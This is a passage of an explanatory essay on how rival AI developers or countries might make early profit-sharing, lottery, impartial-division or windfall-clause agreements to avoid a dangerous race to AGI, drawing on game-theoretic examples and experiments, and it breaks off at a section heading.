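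Moorhouse gives a numerical example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In the example, the two powers each have 10 units of resources today. They expect that without a deal, one of them will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

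Both care about the order of magnitude of what they end up with. Going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so their utility is the base-10 logarithm of their units. For a country at even odds, racing has an expected utility of

0.5 × log(10,000) + 0.5 × log(1) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2,

which is also the utility of having 100 units for certain. The equal split would give it 5,000 units for certain, 50 times as much. The case of a 20% chance of everything is even starker, since the gamble is then worth about 6 units and a guaranteed fifth is worth 2,000.

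A country with win chance p expects a utility of 4p from racing. The equal split gives it a utility of log 5,000, or about 3.7, so it accepts if p is at most about 92%. The same holds for its rival, so both accept if p is between about 8% and 92%.

That is a much wider range than in the worked example, where a leader refused at 64%. The reason is the attitude to risk. The developers in the worked example cared only about the average payoff, and they gained from the rule because it made a disaster less likely. Forethought's example has no disaster in it, so the whole gain comes from replacing a gamble with a certainty. How large the gain is depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value:

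| How utility grows with resources | Sure amount that is as good as racing at even odds | Highest win chance at which a leader accepts an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 92% |
| Square root | 2,550 | 70% |
| In proportion | 5,000 | 50% |

The logarithm is an assumption that probably fits governments better than companies. A country that loses such a race might lose its independence. An outside investor can buy shares in several AI companies and not mind much which one wins. Founders and employees can't diversify so easily, and some want power as well as money, so companies probably fall somewhere between the first row and the last.

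The case for signing gets much stronger if the parties are both risk-averse and exposed to a shared disaster. In the worked example, the chance of disaster is 30% in a race and 10% under a rule. If each country's utility is the logarithm of what it ends up with, and a disaster leaves each with 1 unit, then even a country certain to win the race would sign. It would value the race the same as a guaranteed payoff of about 630 units, and the equal split the same as one of about 2,100.

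Parties with different attitudes to risk can do better than an equal split by trading risk. Forethought gives an example with two people, Annie and Bob, who will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Annie cares only about her average, and Bob's utility is logarithmic. If Bob gives Annie 30 units in the good case and she gives him 8 in the bad one, her average rises from 55 to 66, and his gamble goes from being worth about 32 guaranteed units to about 35. A rich company that can absorb a loss could insure a smaller one in the same way.

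### Why waiting makes a deal harder

Each side has a least amount that it would accept instead of racing. In Forethought's example these amounts add up to less than 10,000, and the difference is the gain that the two can share by making a deal. The gain shrinks as the odds become more lopsided:

| Leader's win chance | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
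| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Some deal is always possible until the race is over, but at 99% the leader insists on at least 91% of everything.

The gain also shrinks on average as time passes, whatever the odds are today. If both sides are rational and share the same information, the average of tomorrow's possible win chances must equal today's win chance, because they would already have adjusted for any change they expected. But a move towards certainty reduces the gain by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. Suppose the leader's win chance is 80% today and will be either 65% or 95% next month, with equal probability. The gain is 8,409 today and will be either 9,577 or 3,689 next month, which averages 6,633.

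The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always divide the gain equally, the leader gets 5,789 units by settling today and either 5,187 or 8,154 by waiting. Waiting is better for the leader even after allowing for the risk. The trailing side loses by waiting, so it has reason to offer the leader better terms now. A deal today that gives the leader 6,700 and its rival 3,300 is better for both than waiting. Forethought concludes that both sides should prefer to settle early from any starting point.

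### When a developer privately knows it is ahead

That conclusion depends on both sides agreeing about the odds. AI developers judge the odds from private information, which can prevent a deal that would have benefited everyone.

Suppose two developers each know only their own strength, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100, and the stronger one always wins. The prize and the dangers are the same as in the worked example, and the developers care only about average payoffs. An equal split is then worth 45 to each, and racing is worth 70 multiplied by the chance of winning. The split takes effect only if both sign.

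A developer with a strength of 60 has a 60% chance of winning, so racing is worth 42 to it, less than the 45 it would get from an equal share. But its signature matters only if its rival also signs, and rivals stronger than about 64 will refuse. Against the remaining rivals, it would win 93% of the time, and racing would be worth 65, so it refuses too. Now only developers weaker than about 41 might sign, and the same reasoning lowers the cutoff to 27, then to 17, and so on until nobody signs, even though signing would have raised every pair's expected total from 70 to 90.

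The agreement collapses completely because the strongest developer is sure to win. If luck alone decided more than about 71% of races, even the strongest would win less than 64% of the time, and every developer would sign. They would also all sign if they feared losing as much as the countries in the last example. In this simple model, everybody accepts the equal split if a developer with the best possible private information would still want it, and otherwise nobody does.

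Refusing a fair offer also tells rivals that a developer probably thinks it is well ahead, and they may respond by racing harder. A leader might therefore sign a deal it dislikes to keep its lead secret, and a laggard might refuse one to look strong, much as Khrushchev boasted about his missiles. A trusted go-between could collect the answers confidentially and announce only whether everybody had agreed. That would help a little, but with two developers, if the deal failed, the one that said yes would still know that the other had refused.

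### News that arrives before the signing

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related problem in 1971. Accurate public news can make everybody worse off if it arrives before they can insure one another.

Suppose that in Forethought's example a perfectly reliable test will reveal the eventual winner the day before the two countries are due to sign, and both know this in advance. The winner will no longer want to share, so each country has to keep its gamble, which is worth 100 to it, instead of exchanging it for 5,000 sure units. The test removes the chance to insure without changing who wins or how much there is to divide.

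Hirshleifer also saw that people have a private reason to get such news even when it is useless to society as a whole. If one country could take the test in secret, it would sign only when it was going to lose. This would make its prospects worth about 7,070 sure units, more than the 5,000 it could get by signing without looking. Its rival's prospects would be worth about 70, less than the 100 from simply racing. A country that suspects the other has already looked should therefore refuse to sign. Each side would need assurance that the other's private tests haven't already revealed who will win, which is hard to give when companies test their own models all the time.

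Tests of AI models are useful to society because they can also reveal that a model is dangerous. Hirshleifer's argument is another reason to sign the agreement before publishing comparisons of who is ahead, but it does not justify skipping safety tests.

Two parties can also miss their chance to agree even when both see it passing. Ginzburg (2024) explains how in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*. Two factions, A and B, are considering a project that needs the approval of both. It will cost each of them c and bring a benefit of 1 to only one of them, but nobody knows which. Ginzburg's example is a railway through two regions. Once the line exists, a large company will build a factory in one of them, but it hasn't yet announced where. After the announcement, the region that lost out will veto the railway forever.

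If the probability that A benefits is p, then A expects p − c from approval and B expects 1 − p − c. Both are willing to approve only while p is between c and 1 − c. With a cost c of 0.3, p has to be between 30% and 70%.

Ginzburg assumes that good news for A tends to arrive sooner than good news for B, so each day without news makes it slightly less likely that A is the beneficiary. A is ready to approve immediately because its prospects worsen as time passes without news. B gains from waiting, but it knows that A will drop out when p falls to c. B therefore delays, sometimes until the last possible moment, at the risk that the announcement comes first and stops the project.

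A project that costs both factions more can have a better chance of approval, because A loses patience earlier and B can't hold out as long. In Ginzburg's example, the chance of approval rises from 46% to 62% when the cost rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The factions always learn at least enough before they decide, and often too much. A deadline usually makes them better off overall, except when A has few members and the cost is high.

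In a race, a developer that announces its successes quickly is in A's position. If it were far ahead, people would probably have heard by now, so each quiet month makes its claim to a lead less believable. A secretive rival gains from the quiet and has a reason to drag out the talks. The comparison is limited because Ginzburg's factions all see the same news and can't compensate each other, while developers have private information but could offer a rival better terms. A deadline would also have to be impossible to extend, yet two developers that would both gain from a late deal would be tempted to reopen the talks.

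### What people choose in experiments

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, thought philosophers would never settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls by reasoning alone, and put the question to students in the United States, Canada and Poland. In groups of five, the students discussed four principles for distributing income: maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average, maximizing the average above a guaranteed floor, and maximizing the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

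*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant first ranked the principles and then played four practice rounds. In each round they chose a principle, a random draw assigned them one of five income classes, and the experimenters paid them a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The group then had to agree unanimously on a principle, for higher stakes, before anybody learned their class. Without agreement, chance would determine their earnings.

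Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three-quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average with no conditions, the closest of the four options to Harsanyi's answer. Only one chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, Rawls's answer. The North American groups typically set the floor at between $10,000 and $12,000 a year, near the poverty line used in the experiment. Groups reached unanimity surprisingly easily. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but the experimenters had mistakenly ended their discussions after five minutes. The 76 groups that agreed unanimously did so for a small reward.

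If AI developers resembled these students, they would guarantee the loser a minimum and let the winner keep the rest. A leader would accept this more readily than equal shares. In Forethought's example, suppose the winner keeps 9,000 units and the loser gets 1,000. At even odds, each side would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for racing. A leader would accept the deal if its chance of winning were at most about 98%, but it would accept an equal split only up to 92%.

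Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents built on language models. The agents also preferred the guaranteed floor, which 29 of 33 groups chose, compared with 23 of 34 human groups in the study's comparison set. But the result depended on the model and the language. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose Rawls's principle, and with American models only 4 did. When the agents' instructions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree. A developer that asked its own model what a fair deal would look like might get an answer that depended as much on the model and language as on fairness.

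*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the largest veil study of principles for AI. It includes five studies with 2,508 participants in Britain. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group with three others, who were really computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. One group member, supposedly picked at random, chose the assistant's principle, which was either to help the people in the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible. In practice, the second principle meant helping those in the richest fields. Half of the participants chose before they knew their own field, and the others chose afterwards.

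In the first four studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high behind the veil. The effect held in the third study, which replaced the written description with a game in which people steered a figure around a field, and in the fourth, where participants knew that their companions were programs. It disappeared in the fifth, where the options were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and shown as charts, so people seem to need the principles described in words to start thinking about fairness.

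Weidinger and colleagues then tested whether people kept their choice after learning that they had a new position in which it would cost them money. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest, the veil made little difference (29% and 33%). The fourth and fifth studies found no effect of the veil on whether people kept their choice.

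This is encouraging for anyone hoping an early agreement will last, but the second choice was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by standing by their principle. The maximum bonus was £1.50. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted that choice far better than their attitude to risk did. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation and risk attitude for 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, so they may have been justifying the choice rather than describing what led to it. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and her colleague Iason Gabriel called the work a proof of concept and said that principles for AI also need democratically legitimate approval.

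Unlike these volunteers, an AI company has investors who can object if it gives up a large advantage for the sake of fairness, and it has far more at stake than £1.50. The experiments are good evidence that people agree easily when they don't know their positions, but weak evidence that a company would honour the agreement once it knew its position.

### Whether developers already know too much

Companies in late 2026 know a great deal about themselves, so the veil of ignorance is thin at best. Forethought concedes that the veil is only partial but argues that this can be enough. In its example, a deal made when the leader has a 90% chance of winning still preserves about 60% of the total as gain, though the even split shifts in the leader's favour as its odds approach certainty.

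Buchanan and Tullock's idea suggests making the rule last longer, so that companies are less sure whom it will favor. A company that is three months ahead today has a good idea of who will have the best model next spring, but a much poorer idea of who will have it in five years. The frequent changes in which company leads the market support this. But anyone who expects AI to take over AI research soon will think that whoever leads next spring will stay ahead, so a five-year rule leaves them no more uncertain than a one-year rule.

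Developers could also agree on matters where they can't infer much from their lead about who would benefit. For example, any of them might have the first serious accident, so they could all promise to help pay for the damage, as in ordinary mutual insurance. This would not remove the incentive to race, and it could even weaken each company's reason to be careful.

Whether developers agree to equal shares depends less on how much they know about their own positions than on how well that knowledge predicts the winner. In the example with private strengths, everybody knew their own strength exactly, but all still signed if luck played a large enough part. If developers' unreleased models mostly determine who wins, an equal split will probably fail, even if it has other merits.

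### Whether the winner would share

A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the proposal, objected that powerful parties have often broken promises they made when they were weaker. The proposal needs an answer to this objection because the winner would be expected to hand over half of everything when nobody could force it to.

Forethought suggests several ways to enforce a deal between countries. They could grow in step, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations. This works only if each side can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to check compliance with their nuclear arms treaties. They also limited missile defences so that neither side could safely attack the other.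 The countries could also build AI systems that would carry out the terms even if the country that owned them objected, or set up a jointly designed force to police the agreement. Moorhouse is unsure such a deal is possible, but is "more hopeful than not".

Nobody has tried the mechanisms that rely on AI, and they would have to work the first time. Having countries grow at the same pace is the most familiar option but also the most fragile, because a country might build the decisive technology in secret.

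In the example, a deal can be worth signing even if the winner might break it. At even odds, if signing left everyone's chance of winning unchanged, any chance of the winner keeping its word would make signing better than racing. But a developer that slows down while its rival cheats is in a worse position. If it ends up with 1 unit for certain in that case, and with 5,000 if the rival keeps the deal, it should sign only if it is at least 54% confident that the rival will keep it.

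People sometimes keep agreements that nobody enforces. In *Liberal egalitarian justice in the distribution of a common output*, Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues (2022) paired people to convert words into numbers for money. One partner, chosen at random, had ten minutes and the other had six. In some sessions, each pair had to agree on a rule for sharing their earnings before either knew who would get the extra time. Afterwards each partner privately proposed a division, which didn't have to follow the rule, and the experimenters carried out one of the two proposals at random. Most pairs agreed that the partners should each keep what they earned in the first six minutes and split the rest equally. Most people then followed the rule, even when it cost them money.

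They did so more often if they had reached the agreement in an informal chat rather than by formal bargaining, and if they expected their partner to do the same. The stakes were only €0.15 a word, and nobody could gain power over their partner by cheating. The result supports the idea that talking to each other and expecting honesty help, but it doesn't show that a company with a decisive lead would behave like a participant with four extra minutes.

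Companies have an advantage over countries because courts can enforce their contracts. But the law helps less with promises about money that doesn't exist yet. Forethought notes that in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that nobody has made. A court's judgment would also have little effect if the winner had become more powerful than the court.

### Signing before anyone understands the terms

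The uncertainty that makes an early deal possible also makes a good one hard to write. Developers might give away something whose value they don't understand and commit the rest of the world to terms that later look foolish. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold theirs for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

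One remedy is to let the parties cancel a badly conceived deal. They could choose in advance a future AI model to decide whether the deal was a mistake, given what anyone could have known when they made it. Separating a real mistake from ordinary regret would be hard, because even a sound insurance contract leaves someone disappointed afterwards. The winner would also have an incentive to argue that the deal was a mistake.

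The agreement could also have an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a date for renegotiation gives each party a reason to race for the strongest position before then, and by that time the odds of winning may be so lopsided that most of the gain from agreeing is gone.

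Limiting how much anyone can promise seems the most robust remedy. Forethought mentions 10% of a party's future resources as an example. If two countries had promised each other only that much, the winner would keep 9,000 units and the loser would get 1,000, the same division as with the guaranteed minimum above. A mistake would take at most a tenth of the winner's resources. But the winner would end up nine times as rich as the loser, so much of the original danger of concentrated power would remain.

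## Divide and choose, reports by rivals, and lotteries

An equal split fails when a developer knows it is far ahead, and developers can't forget what they know. An *impartial method* keeps a party's private interest or knowledge from tilting the outcome in its favor. Some impartial methods work without a veil of ignorance. The most familiar is divide and choose, in which one child cuts a cake and the other picks a slice. Rivals can also judge each other or draw lots.

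### Dividing the seabed

A company that has surveyed an area of deep seabed knows much better than any official where to find the richest nodules, which are lumps of rock containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Article 8 of Annex III to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea therefore has the company do the dividing. An applicant for a new site must propose an area large enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining beyond national waters, chooses one part to keep as a *reserved area* for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is meant to run itself. The applicant may explore the other part.

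Suppose the whole area is worth 100, and the company secretly knows that one part is worth 70 and the other 30. If the Authority reserves the better part with probability q, the company expects

30q + 70(1 − q) = 70 − 40q.

An equal division would give the company 50 for certain. The lopsided division is better on average only if q is below one half, that is, if the Authority chooses worse than a coin toss would. So the Authority doesn't need to know anything about the site, as long as the company can't predict its choice.

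The procedure's weak point is that the International Seabed Authority chooses using the company's own data. A company could make the 70 part look poorer by leaving out its best samples, and the Authority would then reserve the wrong part. The Authority's regulations therefore require applicants to hand over the data they have on both parts, including whatever they used to estimate the values. A commission of experts checks the data and recommends which part to reserve. Its members may have no financial interest in seabed mining and must keep companies' secrets even after they leave, according to the Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025). If the commission suspected that a company had doctored its data, choosing by coin toss would be safer than relying on that data.

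By 2024, applicants had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometres of reserved areas for nodules. Seven contractors sponsored by developing countries, starting with those sponsored by Nauru and Tonga in 2011, had taken up a little over a third of that area (International Seabed Authority, 2024). The rule has given small countries access to sites that others paid to survey.

The rule has worked less well in other ways. One Chinese state-backed contractor contributed a reserved area, and in 2017 another obtained a site made up partly of that area. A country that can get back some of what it gave up has less reason to divide evenly. The original contractor also has the first right to enter a joint venture with the Enterprise on the part it gave up. The Enterprise has barely started, and the Authority's contribution to a United Nations report mentions only an interim director-general.

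Applicants also avoid the rule when they can. Those looking for two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, had trouble collecting enough data to identify two equal sites, so the Authority let them offer a future stake in a joint venture with the Enterprise instead. Every sulphide applicant and three of the four crust contractors chose the stake.

Nobody knows yet whether the two parts of each nodule site were equal. In some reserved areas surveyors took samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart, and in others up to 100 kilometres apart. The International Seabed Authority admits that the data are too poor to classify the deposits properly. According to its Q&A, it is still finalising its rules for commercial mining, so there are no profits to compare.

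### What AI developers could divide

Developers can't split a decisive prize, so under divide and choose the second developer would have no shares to choose between. They can divide chips, customers and future profits, as long as a rule stops any one developer from taking everything.

No AI rule works this way yet, so this example is hypothetical. Two developers have to share a pool of chips and a large government market. The leader values the chips at 70 and the market at 30, while its rival values them at 40 and 60. The leader divides them into two shares, and the rival picks one.

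If the leader doesn't know what its rival wants, the safe course is to make two bundles each worth 50 to itself, with five-sevenths of the chips in one and the remaining chips and the whole market in the other. The rival takes the second bundle, which is worth about 71 to it. But if the leader knows its rival's values, it can put all the chips and just under a sixth of the market in one bundle. The rival still prefers the other bundle, which is worth barely more than 50 to it, and the leader keeps a bundle worth almost 75 to itself.

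Each developer can be sure of getting at least half the value of the chips, by its own estimate, whatever the other knows. Any gain beyond that goes to whoever is better informed, so developers would have a reason to hide what they want the chips for.

Half of the future profits is not enough for a developer that is far ahead, such as the leader with an 80% chance of winning in the worked example. It could cut the profits into five equal pieces and let its rival take one, which would leave it the 72 it expects from an 80/20 split. But the developers would first have to agree on five pieces rather than two, and the right number depends on the size of the lead, which divide and choose doesn't reveal.

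Seabed applicants probably accept half of the area they propose because they would otherwise have no secure legal title to a site. But AI developers can race without anyone's permission. Even the seabed rule depends on countries continuing to respect it, and the Authority warns in its Q&A that attempts to bypass its process "for unilateral gain" could lead to conflict.

### Letting rivals judge each other

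The terms have to depend on the lead, but a developer that reports its own lead has a reason to exaggerate. One solution is to ask only its rivals about it. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) presents a method for partners sharing a profit who disagree about who deserves what. Each partner reports only how much the others deserve relative to each other, and no partner's report affects its own share. If all the reports are compatible with a single division, the method produces that division.

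Suppose four AI developers agree to slow down and pool future profits worth 100. They want the shares to match their chances of winning a race. Here is what each reports about the other three:

| Developer reporting | Relative chances of the others |
|---|---|
| A | B : C : D = 3 : 2 : 1 |
| B | A : C : D = 4 : 2 : 1 |
| C | A : B : D = 4 : 3 : 1 |
| D | A : B : C = 4 : 3 : 2 |

No developer has mentioned its own chances, but the reports determine everyone's share. The others' reports imply that B deserves 0.75 times as much as A, C 0.5 times and D 0.25 times. If A's claim counts as 1, the claims add up to 2.5, so A's share is 1/2.5, or 40%. B gets 30%, C 20% and D 10%.

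Suppose A tries to hurt B by reporting B : C : D = 1 : 2 : 1. The reports are no longer consistent, so the method has to find a compromise without letting A gain from its report. It does the calculation four times, each time ignoring a different developer's report, working out the shares of the other three, and giving that developer whatever is left. The final shares are the averages of the four results.

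When the method sets D aside, it calculates B's share from A's and C's reports. C reports that A deserves 4/3 as much as B, and A reports that C deserves twice as much as B. A reports that D deserves as much as B, while C reports that D deserves 1/3 as much, so the method takes the average, 2/3. (It could also use some other kinds of average.) B's own claim counts as 1, so the total is 1 + 4/3 + 2 + 2/3 = 5, and B gets 20%. A gets 40% and C gets 25%, which leaves 15% for D.

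| Developer set aside | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 26.7 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| C | 40 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 12.5 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Average | 40 | 24.5 | 23.3 | 12.2 |

A's false report costs B 5.5 points, and C and D gain them. A gets 40% whatever it reports.

If the truthful shares match the real chances of winning, all four developers should want to sign. With the worked example's 30% chance of disaster in a race and 10% under the rule, a developer with a 30% chance of winning expects 0.7 × 30 = 21 from racing and 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the rule. Even after A's false report, B expects about 22 from the rule, slightly more than from racing, so it would still sign.

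### Three developers are too few

With four developers, two outsiders can compare any pair. With three, each pair has only one outsider, and de Clippel and colleagues prove that no impartial method can then always both hand out exactly the whole amount and respect a consensus.

A's own report can't affect A's share, so A must get the same share as if A had submitted a report consistent with B's and C's. B's and C's reports determine what that consistent report would be, so they completely fix A's share. B's and C's shares are fixed in the same way, and the three shares may not add up to 100%.

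For example, suppose A reports that B deserves four times as much as C, B reports that C deserves four times as much as A, and C reports that A deserves four times as much as B. Each developer's share is 1/(1 + 4 + 1/4), or about 19%. The shares add up to 57%, and the remaining 43% must go to waste. If the three developers had equal chances of winning, each would expect about 23 from racing and 17 from the rule, so all three would refuse the rule.

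They could give the remainder to somebody outside the race, such as a public fund for safety research. That would avoid the waste, but it wouldn't make the developers more willing to sign. A rule confined to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have this problem. In a two-developer race the method can't be used, because each developer would have only one other to judge.

### What rivals know, and whom they favour

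The method of De Clippel and colleagues requires, for each pair, at least two judges who know both members. In a group of four, every developer therefore has to know enough about all the others, and the method can become unusable if even one doesn't.

AI developers know little about their rivals' unreleased models. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) reviews many studies of people judging their peers. In one, people in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, ranked their neighbours from poorest to richest. Some of the rankings were circular, with A poorer than B, B poorer than C, and C poorer than A, and the rankings matched other measures of wealth only weakly. In another study, residents agreed about who was poor in general but couldn't identify who needed help at that moment. AI developers might likewise agree about which company has the best reputation but be wrong about which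 is ahead now.

The other problem is the judges' motives. The method removes a developer's reason to lie for its own gain but gives it no reason to be truthful. A developer that cares only about its own share gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. A developer that would hate to see a particular rival win can mark it down without reducing its own share, as A did.

People mark down their competitors when they can gain from it. Olckers and Walsh report that employees gave lower grades to coworkers competing for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of other coworkers. In a laboratory art competition, players marked down their direct competitors when the winners had to split the prize, but not when any number of players could win the full amount. Neither study used an impartial method, so they show how strong the temptation is rather than how people would behave without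 it. The website Spliddit offers de Clippel and colleagues' method for dividing credit within a project team, but studies of the site have focused on its other tools.

Collusion is a worse problem than spite because the colluders gain from it. Suppose C and D join A in reporting that B deserves a third of what they really think. All the reports then agree on 50% for A, 12.5% for B, 25% for C and 12.5% for D. Each colluder's report raises the shares of the other two. B would refuse to sign, because it would expect about 11 from signing and 21 from racing. Clever colluders would therefore leave B a little over 23%, just enough for it to sign.

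### Choosing one developer by votes

Developers might agree that only one of them may build the next, more dangerous generation of models. If each developer votes for the most deserving rival and the one with the most votes wins, a developer in second place can improve its own chances by withholding its vote from the leader.

Removing that temptation can lead to surprisingly bad choices. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, consider impartial rules, under which nobody's vote affects its own chance of winning. Suppose two developers vote for each other, and the rule picks the first. If the second withdraws its vote, its own result can't change, so the first still wins, even though it now has no votes and the second has one. Alon and colleagues prove that every impartial rule that doesn't use chance can fail this badly, however many places there are, unless there is a place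 for everybody.

Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, found something similar when each participant has to nominate exactly one other. No impartial rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee both that someone nominated by all the others wins and that the winner has at least one nomination. Their most even-handed rules divide the participants into districts, look for a candidate with majority support in each, and then let everyone else decide between these local winners. The rules require at least seven participants and a default winner, chosen in advance, in case no district produces a candidate, and AI developers would presumably fight over that choice.

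Randomized rules do better. Alon and colleagues suggest splitting the participants at random into two groups, tossing a coin to decide which group supplies the winner, and counting only the votes its members receive from the other group. On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular participant. *Optimal Impartial Selection*, by Fischer and Klimm, raises this guarantee to a half, the best possible.

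Olckers and Walsh describe another remedy, a rule that gives the prize to whoever receives more than a set number of nominations, at least half of the total, and otherwise to no one. In an AI race, an unawarded prize would mean that everyone waits. Among four developers, one could proceed only if the other three all nominated it. If they distrusted each other, the rule would amount to a permanent pause, which a developer far ahead would have no reason to accept.

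None of these rules withstands collusion well. Alon and colleagues show that if even two participants can coordinate their votes, no impartial rule can guarantee much more than picking a winner at random. With four developers and one place, the winner of a plain lottery has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the developer with the most, and no rule that is safe from colluding pairs can guarantee more than a third.

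### Drawing lots

A lottery needs no information about anyone, and it can divide the chance of winning a prize that can't itself be divided. Suppose the two developers in the worked example toss a coin. The winner goes ahead carefully and keeps the whole prize of 100, and the loser stops. The chance of disaster is 10%, the same as under the equal split.

If the developers care only about the average payoff, the coin toss and the equal split are worth the same, 45 to each. Risk-averse developers prefer the split. The table shows the sure amount that each option is worth, using the square root of the payoff for the utility of a risk-averse developer:

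| Developer | Racing | Coin toss | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, risk-neutral | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Even odds, risk-averse | 12 | 20 | 41 |
| 80% chance of winning, risk-neutral | 56 | 45 | 45 |
| 80% chance of winning, risk-averse | 31 | 20 | 41 |

The risk-averse leader would accept an equal split but not a coin toss. The split benefits it mainly by replacing a gamble with a more certain outcome, while the coin toss is still a gamble for the whole prize. A developer therefore accepts the coin toss only if its chance of winning the race is at most about 64%, whatever its attitude to risk. For the equal split, that limit rises from 64% to about 91% if the developer is risk-averse.

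A big advantage of a lottery over an equal split is that it doesn't depend on the winner keeping a promise to share afterwards. It does depend on the loser stopping, but others can check that while the developers are still roughly equal.

But the loser has a strong incentive to cheat. If it raced in secret with an even chance of overtaking the winner, and this raised the chance of disaster to 20%, its expected payoff would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 instead of zero. To prevent this, both developers could put their chips under outside control before the draw. The lottery would also give one company the entire prize, which may worry everyone else more than it worries the two developers.

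A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would still reject a fair coin toss, so the odds would have to favour it. Rivals' reports could set those odds. In the group of four, the shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would become the developers' chances of winning the draw. If these matched their real chances in a race, each would face the same gamble with less danger of disaster, so all would gain, however much they disliked risk.

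Such a lottery can also work when developers are somewhat overconfident. With the worked example's chances of disaster, a developer will accept the draw if its chance of winning there is at least seven-ninths of the chance it believes it has in the race. A lottery can therefore satisfy every developer as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than about 129%. Two developers that each believe they have a 60% chance of winning the race would both accept a fair coin. If each believes it has a 70% chance, their estimates add up to 140%, and no lottery will satisfy them both.

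## The windfall clause

Developers could promise some of the prize to people outside the race before anyone has won it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which a company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become larger than almost any company has earned before. The original purpose was to share the gains from AI with people who might lose their jobs to it. Other researchers have since worked out how the same promise would affect a race.

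### A sliding scale

What a company owes depends on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. A threshold in dollars might look enormous today and ordinary after decades of growth. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest these rates as an illustration:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
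| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose that in 2060 the world produces $268 trillion and one company earns a profit of $5 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. A company whose profit equaled half of world output would owe about 44% of that profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only one that earned enough that year to owe anything.

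The company would sign a contract with a body that distributes the money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of an American company could agree to this without breaching their duty to act in its interests, even if the company might end up giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. They argue that a court would look at what the directors could expect the promise to cost when they signed it. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but that doesn't make the original grant excessive.

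*The Windfall Clause* estimates what signing would cost a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. At a 10% annual discount rate, the expected cost of signing in 2019 would have been $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year.

In return, the company might find it easier to hire researchers who care about the public good, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize it. It would get these benefits immediately and pay only if it became immensely rich. There is a precedent from the race for the atomic bomb. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made a fortune selling uranium. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size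 of the profits.

The promise is cheap only while the windfall is distant and unlikely. By the same method, a company that saw a 20% chance of the same profits starting in five years would face an expected cost of about $576 billion. The legal defence would weaken too, because the company's directors would know that they were probably giving away a very large sum. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign.

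### How a smaller prize makes a race safer

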